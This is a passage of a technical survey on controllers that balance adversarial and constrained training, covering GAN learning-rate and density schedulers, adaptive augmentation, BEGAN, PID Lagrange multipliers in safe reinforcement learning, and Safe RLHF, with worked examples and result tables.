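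The scheduler acts after every batch, because the loss can drift a long way during a single pass through the data. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the loss, so the scheduler uses a moving average:

$$\hat V \leftarrow 0.95\,\hat V + 0.05\,V_{\text{batch}}$$

The average starts at $V^*$. If the true loss jumped to a new level, the average would cover half the distance in about 14 batches.

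Hazimeh and Ponomareva trained more than 25,000 GANs to test the scheduler, which took about six years of GPU time. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each type of GAN and dataset, with five runs of each combination. They then took the best settings and trained each GAN 100 more times from different starting weights. The table gives the average FID of those runs without and with the scheduler (Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes):

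| Type of GAN | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 1.4 → 1.2 | 12.4 → 12.0 | 42.1 → 41.1 | 16.5 → 15.0 |
| Least-squares | 1.3 → 1.3 | 12.2 → 12.1 | 68.1 → 40.9 | 40.6 → 14.5 |
| Wasserstein | 1.1 → 1.0 | 13.8 → 11.6 | 49.9 → 41.8 | 23.4 → 17.1 |

The paper's headline figure is the 27% improvement for the Wasserstein GAN on CelebA. The least-squares GAN's average improved even more on CIFAR-10 and CelebA because a few very bad runs had raised its average without the scheduler. No runs with the scheduler were that bad, which may matter more to an engineer than a slightly better typical result. Most of the other gains are small. The networks were small by today's standards, and the CelebA faces were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

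On CelebA, a GAN with the scheduler needed only a tenth as many tuning trials to match one without it. For most tuning budgets, the scheduler also did better than tuning separate fixed learning rates for the two networks. On MNIST, it beat a schedule that steadily lowered the learning rate regardless of the loss.

Non-saturating and Wasserstein GANs were fairly insensitive to the settings, which could be changed from their defaults by more than a factor of ten. The least-squares GAN was more sensitive. Its results deteriorated sharply when $f_{\max}$ was above 5, because too high a learning rate makes training diverge. It also did badly when $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ were below 0.02, because even a tiny deviation then triggers the full correction. This keeps the loss almost constant, and the model hardly trains.

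Hazimeh and Ponomareva also tested the scheduler on domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled images of one kind and has to work on unlabelled images of another. One network turns each image into a list of features, and a second classifies the image from those features. A discriminator tries to tell which kind of image the features came from, while the first network learns to prevent this. If the first network succeeds completely, the discriminator's loss is again log 4. But the best classifier may need features that contain some information about the kind of image, so the researchers tuned the target loss between half of log 4 and log 4.

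The labelled images were MNIST digits, and the unlabelled ones were digits with altered backgrounds. A classifier without domain adaptation got 60.4% of the altered digits right. With domain adaptation, adding the scheduler improved average accuracy by only about 0.7% after 100 tuning trials. The scheduler helped the worst runs more, raising the lowest accuracy over 100 runs with the best settings by 3%. It also shrank the spread of the middle half of the results by about 40%.

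### Adding and removing connections

Changing the learning rate affects how fast the discriminator learns, but not how much it can learn. *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs* controls the discriminator's capacity through dynamic density adjustment, which changes how many connections it has. The adjustment depends on the balance ratio, a measure of how much the generator gains against the discriminator in one update. The controller adds connections when a high ratio indicates that the discriminator is too weak, and removes some when a low ratio indicates that it is too strong.

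For example, suppose a generator keeps 10% of its connections and the discriminator starts at the same density. Every 1,000 updates, the controller checks whether the average ratio is within the target band of 0.45 to 0.55. If the average is 0.70, the controller raises the discriminator's density to 15%. If the next average is 0.60, it raises the density to 20%. An average of 0.50 leaves the density unchanged, and an average of 0.40 lowers it by five percentage points.

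The full method, ADAPT, also rewires the generator. Every 500 or 1,000 updates, it removes some of the generator's connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number of new ones where the gradient is largest. The generator stays the same size but can use many more connections over the course of training, which in effect makes it stronger. Rewiring alone doesn't reliably help if the generator is already ahead, because it increases the imbalance, so ADAPT also strengthens the discriminator when the ratio rises.

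The relaxed version of ADAPT lets the discriminator grow until it has all its connections, while the strict version lets it have at most half of them. If the discriminator reaches that limit and still needs to be stronger, the controller also rewires it.

The researchers tested two GAN designs, SNGAN and BigGAN, on two datasets each, with four generator densities, which makes 16 cases. Relaxed ADAPT had the best FID in 13 of them. The strict version was also best in 13 of 16 when every method had the same limit on the discriminator. The relaxed version had its clearest advantage when the generator kept only 10% of its connections. The table compares it with a GAN that has a rewired generator and a full discriminator. Compute is a percentage of what it takes to train the same GAN with all its connections:

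| GAN and dataset | ADAPT's FID | ADAPT's compute | FID with a full discriminator | Compute with a full discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | 14.19 | 37% | 17.02 | 59% |
| SNGAN, STL-10 | 35.98 | 47% | 53.65 | 89% |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 10.19 | 10% | 10.58 | 84% |
| BigGAN, TinyImageNet | 19.42 | 30% | 21.14 | 50% |

With a generator at 50% density, the savings mostly disappear, and ADAPT needs 70% to 90% of the full GAN's compute. These figures exclude the compute used to calculate the balance ratio, which is negligible, according to the paper, if the controller doesn't measure the ratio at every update.

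The target band varied between experiments, as did how often the controller acted and by how much. The researchers used 0.5 to 0.65 when testing density adjustment without rewiring, then lowered the band to 0.45 to 0.55 to keep the discriminator slightly stronger and reduce the risk of collapse. On TinyImageNet, with image augmentation, they used 0.3 to 0.4. They lacked the computing power to test the method on the newest GAN designs of the time. Strict ADAPT sometimes beat the relaxed version despite its smaller discriminator. The paper suggests that changing the density may itself disturb the balance, so a controller with less room to change it could give steadier training.

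### Distorting the images a discriminator sees

With a small dataset, the discriminator can get ahead of the generator by memorising the real images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) found evidence of this in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* by training StyleGAN2 on different numbers of face photographs. Every run started well, but then FID began to rise, sooner when there were fewer photographs. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images drifted apart, and its accuracy fell on real photographs it hadn't trained on.

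Karras and colleagues found that making the discriminator smaller generally made results worse and did not prevent overfitting. This doesn't contradict the ADAPT results, which deal mainly with generators weakened by removing connections. Karras and colleagues' method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), keeps the discriminator the same size but shows it randomly distorted images, which are harder to memorise.

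They considered two signals of overfitting. The first needs a validation set, which is a group of real images kept out of training:

$$r_v = \frac{\bar t - \bar v}{\bar t - \bar g}$$

Here $\bar t$, $\bar v$ and $\bar g$ are the discriminator's average raw scores for training, validation and generated images. A positive score means the discriminator classifies the image as real. If training images score 2 on average, validation images 0.5 and generated images −1, then $r_v$ is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The ratio is 0 when validation images score the same as training images on average, and 1 when they score the same as generated images.

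Setting images aside is costly when there are few to begin with, so the second signal uses only the scores of the training images, $D_{\text{train}}$:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

Each training image counts as 1 if its score is positive and −1 if its score is negative, and $r_t$ is the average of these values. If 80% of the scores are positive and the rest are negative, $r_t$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the target that Karras and colleagues chose. Both signals prevented overfitting in their tests.

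The controller changes $p$, the probability of applying each distortion to an image. $p$ starts at zero. After every four batches, or 256 images, the controller raises $p$ by a fixed amount if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. Each step changes $p$ by about 0.0005, so going from 0 to 1 takes about 500,000 images.

The distortions include flips, rotations, shifts, and changes of scale and colour. A GAN trained on rotated photographs ordinarily learns to generate rotated photographs. ADA avoids this by distorting the generated images in the same way before they reach the discriminator. The generator therefore has to produce images that match the real ones after both have been distorted. If the original distribution can be worked out from the distorted one, the generator can only do this by matching the undistorted images too.

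Suppose the only distortion is to turn an image upside down half the time, and the controller applies it with probability $p$. If a share $u$ of the images start upright, the share that the discriminator sees upright is

$$u\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right) + (1-u)\tfrac{p}{2} = \tfrac{p}{2} + (1-p)u$$

All the real photographs are upright, so at $p = 0.8$ the discriminator sees 60% of them upright. If half the generator's images are upside down, the discriminator sees 50% of those upright and can detect the error. At $p = 1$ both figures are 50%, so the generator cannot learn which way up a face should be. As $p$ approaches 1, the difference becomes too small for networks to learn from in practice. In the experiments, distortions were unlikely to leak into the generated images when $p$ stayed below 0.8.

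The best distortion strength depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 face photographs, strong distortion worked best, but with 140,000 (half of them mirror images), every kind of distortion made results worse. The controller also beat the best fixed value of $p$ the researchers found. A fixed value tended to be too strong at the start, before the discriminator had memorised anything, and too weak by the end.

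ADA made the largest difference on the smallest datasets:

| Dataset | Number of images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 overlapping crops | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | About 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Cats | About 5,000 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
| Wild animals | About 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 |

FID is unreliable with so few images. With 1,000 photographs, ADA's FID was no worse than that of a hypothetical generator that copied the training set. Karras and colleagues therefore also used Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a similar score without FID's small-sample bias, and found even larger improvements. For the museum faces, ADA lowered KID, multiplied by 1,000, from 35.66 to 2.41. Starting from a generator already trained on photographs of faces lowered it to 3.16 without ADA and 0.81 with ADA, so a small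 dataset benefits from both.

### Reaching the target without reaching equilibrium

The main objection to controllers is that holding a measurement at its target doesn't bring the networks to equilibrium. The optimality gap, for example, can be zero in a GAN that has learned nothing. ADA and ADAPT are designed to keep the discriminator somewhat ahead, not to reach the ideal state. In an ideal GAN, the discriminator couldn't tell real images from fakes, so nothing would lead it to give 80% of real images a positive score, and the balance ratio would be undefined.

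The gap-aware scheduler aims for the loss of an ideal GAN and usually brings the actual loss closer to it. For the Wasserstein GAN on MNIST, it made the average gap 38 times smaller, but FID improved only from 1.1 to 1.0. On CelebA, a 70-fold reduction came with a much larger improvement in FID. The scheduler seems to help, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much. The failures with very small $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ show that forcing the loss to stay near its ideal value can stop the networks from learning.

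A less successful controller from 2025 makes the objection more serious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Co-advancing Optimizer*, use reinforcement learning to train an agent that multiplies the discriminator's learning rate by a number between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is highest when the generator's and discriminator's losses are equal. (*Two-flow Feedback Multi-scale Progressive Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) adds a similar learned "balancer".)

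Equal losses aren't necessarily a sensible target. In an ideal non-saturating GAN, the generator's loss is 0.693 and the discriminator's is 1.386, or 0.693 if its formula halves each term. With the usual formula, both losses would be about 0.96 if the discriminator scored real images 0.62 and fakes 0.38, even though it could still tell them apart.

On MNIST, the agent cut the discriminator's learning rate almost to zero whenever the generator's loss was slightly higher. Even so, the GAN overfitted late in training, and it also clearly overfitted on 128 × 128 pixel images. At 512 × 512 pixels, training failed because the discriminator learned almost nothing from the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make up for a network that isn't capable enough. They don't compare FID scores with and without the agent, so the method's benefit is hard to judge.

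A controller can also reach the end of its usable range. With only 2,000 face photographs, ADA raised $p$ almost to 1, beyond the safe range, and FID began to get worse once $p$ passed about 0.5. *GenFirst* (2026) reports a similar problem outside GANs, in a system that trains an image compressor together with a generative model. A controller adjusted how strongly the generative model's loss affected the compressor, with the aim of holding the error in the reconstructed images at 0.055. Early in training the error was far above this target, so the controller quickly pushed the loss's influence towards its minimum. Adjusting the controller's settings never made training stable.

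### Deciding when to switch sides

A controller from August 2026 uses a statistical test to decide which network to train. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, train the discriminator until there is enough evidence that it can separate real images from fakes, then train the generator until there is enough evidence that the separation has shrunk. For one real image $x$ and one fake $y$, the evidence during the discriminator's turn is

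$$E = \frac{4\,D(x)\,(1 - D(y))}{(1+a)^2}$$

The discriminator's output $D$ is now a probability, and $a$ is the separation to test for, measured as the average output for real images minus the average for fakes. If $a$ is 0.1, $E$ is 0.83 when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both images, and 2.1 when it outputs 0.8 for the real image and 0.2 for the fake. When the true separation is no more than $a$, the average of $E$ is at most 1.

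The controller keeps a running product of these values and switches to the generator when the product reaches a threshold, such as 10. If the separation never exceeded $a$ during that turn, the product would have at most a 10% chance of reaching 10, even though the controller checks it after every update. Each network gets between one and ten updates per turn.

Kim and colleagues compared this with fixed schedules on CIFAR-10, using two losses. The hinge loss ignores images that the discriminator already classifies correctly by a clear margin. The table gives average FID over five runs:

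| Training schedule | Non-saturating loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator update per generator update | 83.4 | 80.3 |
| The same, with a learning rate four times the generator's | 35.0 | 31.1 |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Statistical controller | 15.9 | 13.2 |

With the non-saturating loss, the controller clearly beats the fixed schedule of five discriminator updates, and it does so with all four threshold combinations tested. With the hinge loss, the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. All the schedules had the same number of generator updates, but the controller could use more discriminator updates. In a smaller test on artificial data, it often gave the discriminator the maximum of ten updates and the generator only one. A fixed ten-to-one schedule would have been a useful comparison, since some of the gain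 may come from training the discriminator more.

The test doesn't remove the objection about equilibrium. Kim and colleagues point out that the generator's turn can end either because the fakes have become more like the real images or because the frozen discriminator can no longer detect how they differ.

### Controllers in diffusion distillation

Adversarial training is now a common way to speed up diffusion models. In adversarial distillation, a student model learns to produce results similar to those of the original model, the teacher, in one or a few passes. A discriminator compares the student's output with real data or with the teacher's output. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes versions for generating images and video and for sharpening low-resolution pictures.

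Several recent systems use remedies fixed in advance. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) uses spectral normalisation in the trainable part of its discriminator. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) and *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) use relativistic discriminators. *ADT* (2025), which fine-tunes diffusion models with a discriminator, gives the generator fewer updates because the generator easily learns to exploit the discriminator's weaknesses.

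*StocBench* (2026) still uses feedback, through a balancing mechanism similar to BEGAN's. It also gives the discriminator five updates for each generator update and adds a gradient penalty. Its student has a second loss for matching the teacher, so it doesn't depend on the discriminator alone.

*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) turned pretrained diffusion models into one-step generators and found that augmenting the discriminator's images gave poor results, possibly because the diffusion models had already been trained on augmented data. Adding a small penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images prevented overfitting and improved results significantly. With the best settings, FID was 3.62 after training on 0.2 million images and 1.66 after 5 million.

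Newer losses have probably made controllers less necessary for keeping training stable. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* credits R3GAN's loss with making many earlier tricks unnecessary, although R3GAN still needed a different penalty strength for each dataset. There is little direct evidence for this, because these studies don't compare the new losses with and without a controller. The case for ADA on small datasets is stronger. The StyleGAN2 baseline that Karras and colleagues used already had a gradient penalty on real images but still overfitted when there were too few of them.

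## Adjusting the weight between two losses

The controllers in the previous section change the discriminator's learning speed, size or input. A controller can also leave both learners running and adjust the weight of each term in an objective, depending on whether a measured quantity is above or below a target.

### BEGAN

The discriminator in *BEGAN* is an autoencoder, so it outputs a reconstructed image instead of a score. Its loss on an image, $\mathcal{L}$, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the image and the reconstruction. The discriminator learns to reconstruct real images $x$ well and generated images $G(z)$ badly, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator reconstructs well:

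$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathcal{L}(x) - k\,\mathcal{L}(G(z)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}(G(z))$$

The weight $k$ sets how much the discriminator's second task counts. Training starts at $k = 0$, where the discriminator is an ordinary autoencoder that takes no notice of the generator. After every step, $k$ changes according to

$$k \leftarrow k + \rho\,\big(\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(G(z))\big)$$

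and always stays between 0 and 1. Here $\gamma$ is the target ratio of the generated-image loss to the real-image loss, and $\rho$ is the gain, which was 0.001 in the experiments.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, the real-image loss is 0.10 and the generated-image loss is 0.03. The target for the generated-image loss is then 0.05, so it is 0.02 too low, and $k$ rises by 0.00002. This puts slightly more weight on training the discriminator to reconstruct generated images badly, which pushes the generated-image loss up towards 0.05. One step makes almost no difference, but 10,000 steps like it would raise $k$ by 0.2. If the generated-image loss were 0.07 instead, $k$ would fall by the same amount, and the discriminator's training would shift towards reconstructing real images well.

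The paper calls this proportional control, but strictly speaking it is integral control, because $k$ adds up all past errors instead of depending only on the latest one. Integral control tends to overshoot, which causes problems in the constrained training described below.

*BEGAN* also combines the two losses into a measure of convergence:

$$\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{L}(x) + \left|\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(G(z))\right|$$

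In the example, $\mathcal{M}$ is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. It falls when the discriminator gets better at reconstructing real images and when the ratio gets closer to its target. In the paper's run on face photographs, $\mathcal{M}$ tracked image quality well, and the researchers halved the learning rate whenever $\mathcal{M}$ stalled. The paper suggests that $\mathcal{M}$ can also reveal a collapsed model. That seems optimistic, because the formula contains only average losses. A generator that produced only one face could still have a low $\mathcal{M}$ if the discriminator's error on that face happened to put the ratio near its target.

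To test the balancing, the researchers limited one network at a time. They gave the generator only 16 random numbers as input and let the discriminator compress each image to 128 numbers, then swapped the two sizes. Both runs remained stable. Limiting the discriminator made the images worse, while limiting the generator left them about as good and as varied as before. The researchers did not do a matching run with $k$ fixed, so it isn't clear how much of this stability came from the controller.

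The choice of $\gamma$ affects the images more visibly. Across values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a higher $\gamma$ produced more varied faces with more flaws, while low values produced faces that looked too uniform. According to the paper, a low $\gamma$ makes the discriminator focus on reconstructing real images. A low $\gamma$ also requires fakes to be much easier to reconstruct than real photographs, which probably favours smooth, typical faces. Samples from the 128 × 128 pixel model included no glasses and few older people.

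*BEGAN* had an inception score of 5.62 on CIFAR-10, a figure now only of historical interest. The inception score is an older measure that uses a recognition network to assess image quality and variety together, and higher is better. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 7.72, and real images scored 11.24.

### Limiting what the discriminator can know

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate by limiting how much information about each image it can use. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and the discriminator has to judge the image from that list.

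The amount of information is the average KL divergence between the encoder's noisy output and a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the encoder outputs one number, centred on $m$ for real images and $-m$ for fakes, with noise of standard deviation 1. The divergence is $m^2/2$, so a limit of 0.5 allows $m$ to be at most 1. At $m = 1$, the two groups overlap so much that the discriminator can classify at most 84% of images correctly. Without a limit, the encoder could move the groups any distance apart.

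The discriminator's loss gains a penalty of $\beta(\text{KL} - I_c)$, where $I_c$ is the limit, and the weight $\beta$ changes after each step:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \alpha(\text{KL} - I_c)\big)$$

$\beta$ rises while the encoder passes on more information than the limit allows and falls while it passes on less. As in *BEGAN*, the weight accumulates past errors.

Peng and colleagues tested the method mainly on imitation learning. A simulated humanoid had to copy a recorded human movement from a single demonstration, with a discriminator comparing its movements with the recording. All the runs used $I_c = 0.5$. The table gives the average error in the angles of the joints, in radians:

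| Training method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminator | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| With information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| With both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward, no discriminator | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

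The information limit helped most with the acrobatic movements and the dance. For running, which is easier, a gradient penalty did just as well. When the demonstration was a video instead of recorded joint positions, only the method with the information limit learned to run.

Adapting $\beta$ during training gave the best results overall. Small fixed values gave results no better than an ordinary discriminator's, while large fixed values sped up early learning but gave worse final results. Karras and colleagues' controller for image distortion also beat the best fixed setting.

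The information limit also improved image generation, at least by the standards of 2018. On CIFAR-10, a plain GAN and one with a fixed amount of noise tended to diverge late in training, while one with the information limit remained stable. Adding a gradient penalty to the information limit gave the best FID in the comparison, 18.1, but adding spectral normalisation instead often made training diverge.

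### A multiplier as a player

The weight $\beta$ is an example of a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use multipliers to train robots that should earn as much reward as possible without, say, hitting too many obstacles. If $J_R$ is the policy's average reward, $J_C$ its average cost and $d$ the cost limit, the combined objective is

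$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy, the model being trained, learns to raise $L$. The multiplier $\lambda$, a single number, is adjusted to lower $L$, so it rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. This makes training a zero-sum game between the policy and $\lambda$.

It can even be the circling game $xy$. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $x$, earns a reward equal to its speed, incurs a cost equal to its speed and has a cost limit of 5. Then

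$$L = x - \lambda(x - 5) = 5 - (x-5)(\lambda - 1)$$

The robot chooses its speed $x$ to minimize $(x-5)(\lambda-1)$, while the multiplier $\lambda$ is adjusted to maximize it. At equilibrium, $x = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

If the robot starts slowly and both sides learn in very small steps, $\lambda$ stays at zero until the speed passes the limit of 5, so the speed keeps rising. With a multiplier learning rate of 1, $\lambda$ reaches the correct value of 1 only when the speed peaks at 6. The speed is still over the limit, so $\lambda$ continues to rise, and it is 2 by the time the speed is back to 5. That is twice the penalty needed, so the speed falls to 4 before the cycle starts again.

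The multiplier is always a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Their remedy was PID control, which is common in industrial machinery. It adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising:

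$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\,(J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})_+\big)_+$$

Here $I$ is the running total of past violations, which can't go below zero, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The derivative term therefore resists increases in cost but not decreases.

To see why the proportional term helps, let $e$ be the robot's speed minus the limit. The speed changes at the rate $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = K_P e + K_I \int e$, differentiating once more gives

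$$\ddot e + K_P\,\dot e + K_I\, e = 0$$

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with $K_P$ as the friction. When $K_I$ is 1, it has the same eigenvalues as the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty of strength $K_P$, so $K_P$ damps the circling in both games in the same way.

| Controller ($K_I = 1$) | Highest speed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 6.00 | Swings between 4 and 6 for ever |
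| $K_P = 1$ | 5.55 | Small swings that die out |
| $K_P = 2$ | 5.37 | Returns to 5 without dropping below it |
| $K_P = 2$, $K_D = 1$ | 5.32 | Returns to 5 without dropping below it |

In the last row, the penalty starts when the speed reaches 4.5, before the robot breaks the limit. Raising $K_I$ alone also reduces the overshoot. At $K_I = 100$, the speed peaks at 5.1, but the multiplier still swings between 0 and 2, ten times as fast.

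Stooke and colleagues found much the same pattern in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The cost oscillated or overshot in most tasks when they used the ordinary multiplier. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 50, adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of random noise whenever $K_I$ was above 0.0001. The proportional term also reduced total violations in all four tasks they examined in detail, over a wide range of $K_I$ below 0.1. A fast integral controller with $K_I = 0.1$ removed the oscillations too, but its multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

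Stooke and colleagues made two further changes that have little to do with damping. The first divides the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) does the same when training models that take both images and text. The second rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, because otherwise rewards ten times as large would need a multiplier ten times as large to have the same effect. With this rescaling, training was almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

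### How well damping works

Later evidence for PID multipliers is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. The largest comparison, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), used 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. Neither method was consistently better, and the better one could change with the cost limit on the same task. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID multiplier ended with a cost of 27.5 and the ordinary one with 9.1. In another, with a limit of 25, the PID multiplier earned more reward and stayed within the limit, while the ordinary one narrowly exceeded it.

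Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and a $K_P$ of 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the values Stooke and colleagues used. The two setups may scale costs differently, but the study probably provides little evidence about strong damping.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) found in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that a proportional term reliably steadied the multiplier, whereas momentum, a standard way of smoothing updates in ordinary training, did not. The problem is harder with several constraints at once. *LOCU* (2026) reports that PID multipliers held the cost fairly steadily near its limits only within a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 0.001$.

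Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to make the controller less sensitive to its settings. Their method, ADRC, estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than the multiplier, such as the policy learning to earn more reward, and compensates for it. It also starts with a limit equal to the robot's current cost and tightens it gradually. The table gives the share of training in which the cost was above the real limit. The first column names the learning algorithm and the task:

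| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, racing to a goal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, racing to a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row, though the last two differences are within the variation between runs. Even in the best result, the robot was over its limit for more than a quarter of training. ADRC also still needs tuning. In the racing task with PPO, changing one of its settings from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

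*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the multiplier's best response to a fixed policy, which is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest value allowed if the cost is above it. The same jump causes trouble in $xy$. Adding a penalty of $\lambda^2/2b$ to the multiplier's loss removes the jump, because the best response becomes $b(J_C - d)$ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. But this is proportional control with no memory, so the cost never quite comes down to the limit. The robot in the earlier example needs a multiplier of 1, so with $b = 10$ its speed would settle at 5.1.

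Yu and colleagues therefore add a second cost to the signal, an average that gives more weight to the most successful attempts, so that the penalty can start before the policy breaks the limit. They prove that the method can reach the exact optimum, but only if $b$ has a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which no one knows in advance. In video-game-like tasks, the method earned more average reward than human players in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit.

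### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Training language models involves a similar trade-off, because the most complete answer to a dangerous question is also the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative one. The language model learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost plus a constant $d$ at or below zero, and a multiplier enforces this limit.

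"Safe RLHF" applied three rounds of its training method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of harmful responses on its test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements, since each round added new annotations, and the last two added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

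A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the model improved on one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model trained with the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out individual harmful responses. If nine responses score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit.

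Circling is a particular problem here because developers release the last version of a model, not an average over training. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply optimistic updates to both the model and the multiplier. They prove that the last version converges to the optimum if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For real networks, which can't represent every distribution, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the approximation errors.

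### Who chooses the target

All these methods replace a fixed weight with a target, but the targets mean very different things:

| Method | What the target limits or fixes | How someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| *BEGAN* | How easy fakes are to reconstruct compared with real images | By looking at the variety and quality of samples |
| Information limit | How much the discriminator can know about each image | By trial runs |
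| Safe reinforcement learning | The robot's average cost | By deciding how much damage is acceptable |
| Safe RLHF | The average score from a learned cost model | By checking how often responses are harmful |

The first two targets have no meaning outside training, so an engineer can reasonably pick whatever gives the best results. A cost limit is a decision about acceptable harm, and the person who tunes the controller may not be the right one to make it. Setting the limit also takes some knowledge of the task. In one of the navigation tasks that Spoor and colleagues studied, lowering the limit below about 20 sharply reduced the reward, while raising it above 20 added little. For this reason, they recommend testing methods at several limits. They also ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, since individual runs often exceed the limit.

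In Safe RLHF, the annotators partly choose the target too, because their labels determine where the cost model puts zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. By the third round, the cost model agreed with those labels about 86% of the time, so a language model can meet its cost limit exactly and still be more harmful than its score indicates.

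## Choosing opponents in self-play games

The remedies described so far change how two players learn. When the players are game-playing programs, engineers can also choose which opponents each one trains against. The simplest choice is the latest version of the program itself. This copy is always an even match, so the program both wins and loses often and has plenty to learn from. But a program can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any stronger.

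### Cycling through strategies

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first version of a program always plays rock. A second version trained to beat it will always play paper, a third will play scissors, and a fourth will play rock again. Each version wins every round against the one before, so training appears to succeed every time. But the fourth version is the same as the first, and each version loses every round to an opponent that always plays the right counter-move.

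Whether this can happen depends on the game. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A-PSRO*, call a game transitive if every strategy has a single strength $f$ and the result between two strategies is the difference:

$$U(A,B) = f(A) - f(B)$$

In a purely transitive game, if B beats A by 2 and C beats B by 1, then C beats A by 3. A program that keeps beating its latest opponent in such a game is improving. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, which means every strategy's average result against all strategies is zero. Most real games have both a transitive and a cyclic part, so a program can improve for a while and then start cycling through strategies without getting better.

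The oldest remedy is fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best response (BR) to the average of all the opponent's past strategies:

$$\pi^{t+1} = \text{BR}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \pi^k\right)$$

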